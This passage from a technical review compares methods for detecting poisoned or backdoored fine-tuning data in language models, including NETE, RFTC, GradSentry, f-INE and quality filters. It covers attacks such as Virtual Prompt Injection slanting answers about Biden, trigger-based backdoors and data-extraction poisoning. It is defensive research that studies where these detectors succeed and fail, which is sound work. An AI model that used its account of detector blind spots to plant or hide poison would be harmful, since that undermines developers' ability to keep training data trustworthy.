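Editing tends to lower the probability of clean text more than poisoned text, so NETE flags texts with a low d. One likely reason is that random replacements fit a clean sentence worse than its original words, while poisoned text often has awkward words that a replacement can improve.

The table compares NETE with ONION and with whole-text log-probability, which carries essentially the same information as perplexity. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance performance.

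| Poisoned text | Log-probability | ONION | NETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, rare words | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Yelp reviews, poetry style | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Tweets, song-lyric style | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Tweets, Shakespearean style | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

NETE helped most with tweets rewritten as song lyrics, where the other two scores were worse than chance. Log-probability alone did very well on Virtual Prompt Injection, the attack that Yan and colleagues used to slant answers about Joe Biden. This is surprising because the poisoned examples are so fluent, but the clean and poisoned instructions may have differed in topic or format, which would make them easy to separate for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

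AUROC also doesn't reflect the difficulty of choosing a threshold. When Peng and colleagues set one using 200 known rare-word poisons and applied it to other kinds of trigger, NETE averaged 0.77 and ONION 0.76, so NETE lost most of its advantage. Few developers have 200 known poisons with which to set a threshold.

NETE's results levelled off at about 50 edited versions, so each text needs roughly 51 scoring passes. ONION needs 20 for a 19-word sentence and 229 for a 228-word review, so NETE needs fewer passes only on longer texts.

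### Comparing responses with a reference model

Many attacks add the same malicious sentence to every poisoned response. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* introduces RFTC, a method that looks for such sentences in four steps:

1. A small reference model answers the same input.
2. RFTC splits the training response into sentences. For each one, it computes the share of adjacent word pairs that also occur in the reference answer. If the lowest share is below 10%, the example is suspicious.
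3. It represents each suspicious response by its words, giving more weight to words that few responses contain, and groups similar responses.
4. It keeps the group whose members differ most from one another and discards the other groups, because responses that share a malicious sentence resemble one another.

Suppose the reference translation is "The meeting started at ten" and the training response is "The meeting began at ten. Buy now from us." Two of the four word pairs (50%) in the response's first sentence match the reference. None of the three in the second sentence match, so the example is suspicious. If the response were not split into sentences, two of its eight word pairs (25%) would match, and it would pass.

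The table gives the detection rate, followed by the false-positive rate. IWSLT2017 and WMT18 are Chinese-English translation datasets, and CoQA is a question-answering dataset. The combination trigger is a pair of interjections, such as "well" and "oh". The study has no ONION results for the last two triggers.

| Dataset | Trigger | RFTC | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | Rare word | 97.6% / 0.0% | 100% / 76.5% |
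| IWSLT2017 | Combination | 97.1% / 0.0% | – |
| IWSLT2017 | Syntactic | 96.2% / 0.0% | – |
| WMT18 | Rare word | 99.7% / 0.0% | 100% / 85.4% |
| WMT18 | Combination | 99.7% / 0.0% | – |
| WMT18 | Syntactic | 99.8% / 0.0% | – |
| CoQA | Rare word | 96.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 58.7% |
| CoQA | Combination | 95.9% / 0.0% | – |
| CoQA | Syntactic | 98.2% / 0.0% | – |

ONION's false-positive rates are so high partly because its threshold was zero, and a tuned threshold would have been a fairer comparison. RFTC still used less than a fifth of ONION's computation per example. Scoring each whole text once with GPT-2 would probably take less computation than either.

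Both stages of RFTC are necessary. The reference comparison alone flagged 11% to 15% of clean translations. Grouping alone flagged 23% to 44% of clean translations in samples of 10,000 with 1% poison. The full method flagged no clean examples in those samples, but its detection rate for rare-word triggers fell to 65.4%, which would leave about 35 of the 100 poisoned examples in each sample.

RFTC also discards data even when a dataset contains no poison, because step 4 keeps only one group. It removed 4.7% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.4% of CoQA when these datasets were entirely clean.

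The larger limitation is that the attacks in these tests repeated fixed outputs. A screen that counts repeated phrases in responses might find such attacks without a reference model. The summaries that promoted Gibble had no fixed sentence, and two good summaries of the same review can share few word pairs. On open-ended tasks like summarization, the reference comparison would probably mark much of the clean data as suspicious.

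### The shape of a gradient

During training, each example pushes the model's parameters in a particular direction. The gradient describes that push. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine the gradient of the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. They break the gradient into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, keep the 16 strongest, and compute:

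pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to have a high H. The suggested explanation is that the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from the same example.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the data poisoned. Filtering by H cut the attack success rate to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The table shows the percentage success rates before and after ONION.

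| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | CBA | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 84.6 → 5.9 | 49.8 → 1.1 | 91.4 → 1.5 | 99.0 → 92.6 |
| FreebaseQA | 99.5 → 91.1 | 97.2 → 91.4 | 94.0 → 17.6 | 99.5 → 99.3 |
| CoQA | 98.8 → 96.4 | 98.4 → 96.8 | 95.0 → 93.0 | 99.0 → 97.8 |
| NQ | 97.8 → 92.0 | 99.0 → 83.3 | 95.9 → 53.0 | 99.1 → 97.7 |

ONION did poorly even against rare words on three of the datasets, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 8 to 25 points. The gradient filter found every poisoned example. Its reported F1 scores imply a false-positive rate of roughly 8% to 10% on WebQA and below 1% elsewhere. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model, so screening 52,000 examples would take less than an hour.

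However, these attacks all added the same invitation to click a link, which may explain much of the detector's success. The last layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, and tokens that the model already predicts well contribute very little. An unexpected phrase after a short answer adds several large terms. A perplexity filter that scored responses might therefore detect many of the same examples, but the comparison used ONION, which looks for odd words in the input.

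Results for gradient methods also vary between studies. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on CoQA, GraCeFul, an earlier method that groups examples by their gradients, found at least 99% of the poisoned examples with almost no false positives. In the RFTC study, also on CoQA, it found 66.7% of the examples with combination triggers and flagged 21.1% of the clean ones.

### Estimating influence on behaviour

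Influence methods estimate how much a training example contributed to a particular answer. The exact approach would be to remove the example, retrain and compare the two models, but this is far too expensive to do for every example. A common approximation uses gradients from the original training run. If the model takes a small training step on example z with learning rate η, then:

fall in loss on test answer t ≈ η × (gradient for t · gradient for z)

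A positive product means that training on z makes the test answer more likely.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the slanted Biden answers. They added 50 of them to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. Their test answers came from ten two-choice questions in which one option was critical of Biden. The 20% of examples with the highest influence included more than 60% of the poison. LESS, an existing method that averages gradient similarity over the checkpoints, found 44%.

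f-INE does better because it compares the whole distribution of similarities with and without an example. One poisoned story about Biden's childhood was only mildly critical, and LESS gave it a score of 0.04. Its similarity to the test answers was unusually high at a few checkpoints, so f-INE scored it 2.64 and placed it in the top 10%.

Finding 30 of 50 fluent poisons is good compared with what perplexity usually achieves on such text. The developer would still have to review about 180 clean examples, and would already need to suspect that the model was biased against Biden. A developer who suspected this could more simply search the data for "Biden", which would probably find nearly all of the poison. Influence is more useful when the poisoned examples don't mention the topic, as in the concealed attack of Wallace and colleagues, but f-INE's test did not include such a case.

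*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) tries to detect poisoned examples without prior knowledge of the attack. The method computes each training example's influence on a set of test texts, reverses the sentiment of those texts, and computes the influence again. A normal example's influence should change sign, so the method treats an example as suspicious if its influence is strong and keeps the same sign.

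Li planted 1,000 mislabelled James Bond examples among 50,000. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned. Li reports this as a true positive rate of 3.5%, but that figure is the precision, and picking examples at random would have given a precision of 2%. The detection rate was 2.3%. None of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss were poisoned.

Even so, retraining without the 653 examples brought the model's answers back to roughly those of a clean model on the tasks where the attack had worked. Perhaps the 23 poisoned examples had an unusually large effect, or perhaps removing 630 influential clean examples changed the answers. Removing other influential clean examples as a control would help distinguish these explanations. The attack was also weak, raising the overall share of positive classifications only from 62.1% to 64.4%. Li chose the 100 test texts with the highest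 concentration of trigger words, so this experiment did use knowledge of the attack.

A second experiment, on school maths problems, used the first 100 test questions instead. The attack gave 1% of the training problems the same nonsensical answer. Of the 100 examples the method ranked most suspicious, 15 were poisoned, and removing all 100 eliminated the nonsensical answer.

### Rating the quality of each example

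Slanting an answer can also lower its quality, and Yan and colleagues used this to filter the data for Virtual Prompt Injection. They had ChatGPT rate every instruction and response, and kept only the examples that scored above a threshold from earlier work on data quality.

The test data included 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the total. The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, so it discarded roughly 82% of the clean data. The second column below shows how many points GPT-4's rating of answers, out of ten, fell when the model that wrote the poison was told to slant them. The third column is calculated from the reported size and poisoning rate of the filtered data.

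| Planted bias | Fall in answer quality | Poisoned examples left out of 520 | Share of filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Against Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15% |
| For OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Against abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70% |
| For abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90% |
| For Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14% |

The filter worked when the slant made the answers noticeably worse. It removed pro-Biden poisoned examples at a slightly lower rate than clean ones, so the poisoned share of the dataset rose. Randomly cutting the dataset to the same size would have left about 93 poisoned examples.

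After filtering, the model behaved about the same as a clean model on the first three biases in the table. The same was true for an attack that inserted an irrelevant line into code, where about six poisoned examples remained. The other three biases weakened but did not disappear. Yan and colleagues did not run the filter on their smaller attack, which used 52 poisoned examples about Biden. At the same detection rate, one or two of those would remain.

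A major drawback of the filter is the amount of data it discards. Adding clean examples about the targeted topic avoids that loss. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, adding clean Biden examples equal to another 1% of the data cut the share of negative responses from 44.5% to 13.0%. However, the developer has to guess which topic needs clean examples.

A quality filter can be much cheaper to run than ChatGPT. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a ready-made quality classifier rated all of the paper's poisoned pretraining texts as low quality, though those texts were not designed to be stealthy. The paper gives their perplexity as 8.6, which would be low for prose, yet it suggests that a perplexity filter could remove them too. That would make sense if 8.6 is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which would then be about 5,400.

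### Ordinary questions as poison

Quality ratings offer little help when the poisoned answers are good. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who wants a model to reveal questions that other people contributed to its training data. Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on some topic with a suitable question. With 50 of these examples, the attacker could recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, up from 2.4%.

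Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean maths examples and tried three text anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, which learn what typical text looks like and flag departures from it. They ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on both together. Five of the nine combinations detected none of the poisoned examples.

CVDD performed best when applied to responses, detecting 38.8% of the poison with a precision of 36.9% and an F1 score of 0.378. Its cutoff flagged 2% of the texts, matching the true share of poison, which a developer would not know. A language-model judge that rated relevance, safety and privacy found 4.1% of the poison. The study did not test a perplexity filter, but well-formed maths questions give such a filter little to detect.

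Counting repeated requests might have been a simpler way to find the poisoned examples. On instructions alone, DATE had a detection rate of 40% but a precision of 2%. These figures seem incompatible if it flagged only about 100 texts and 100 were poisoned, because detecting 40 of them would give a precision of about 40%. But the researchers removed duplicate texts first, and many poisoned requests may have been identical. If there were only five distinct poisoned requests and DATE flagged two of them, both figures would follow. In that case, counting requests before removing duplicates would have revealed five that each appeared about 20 times.
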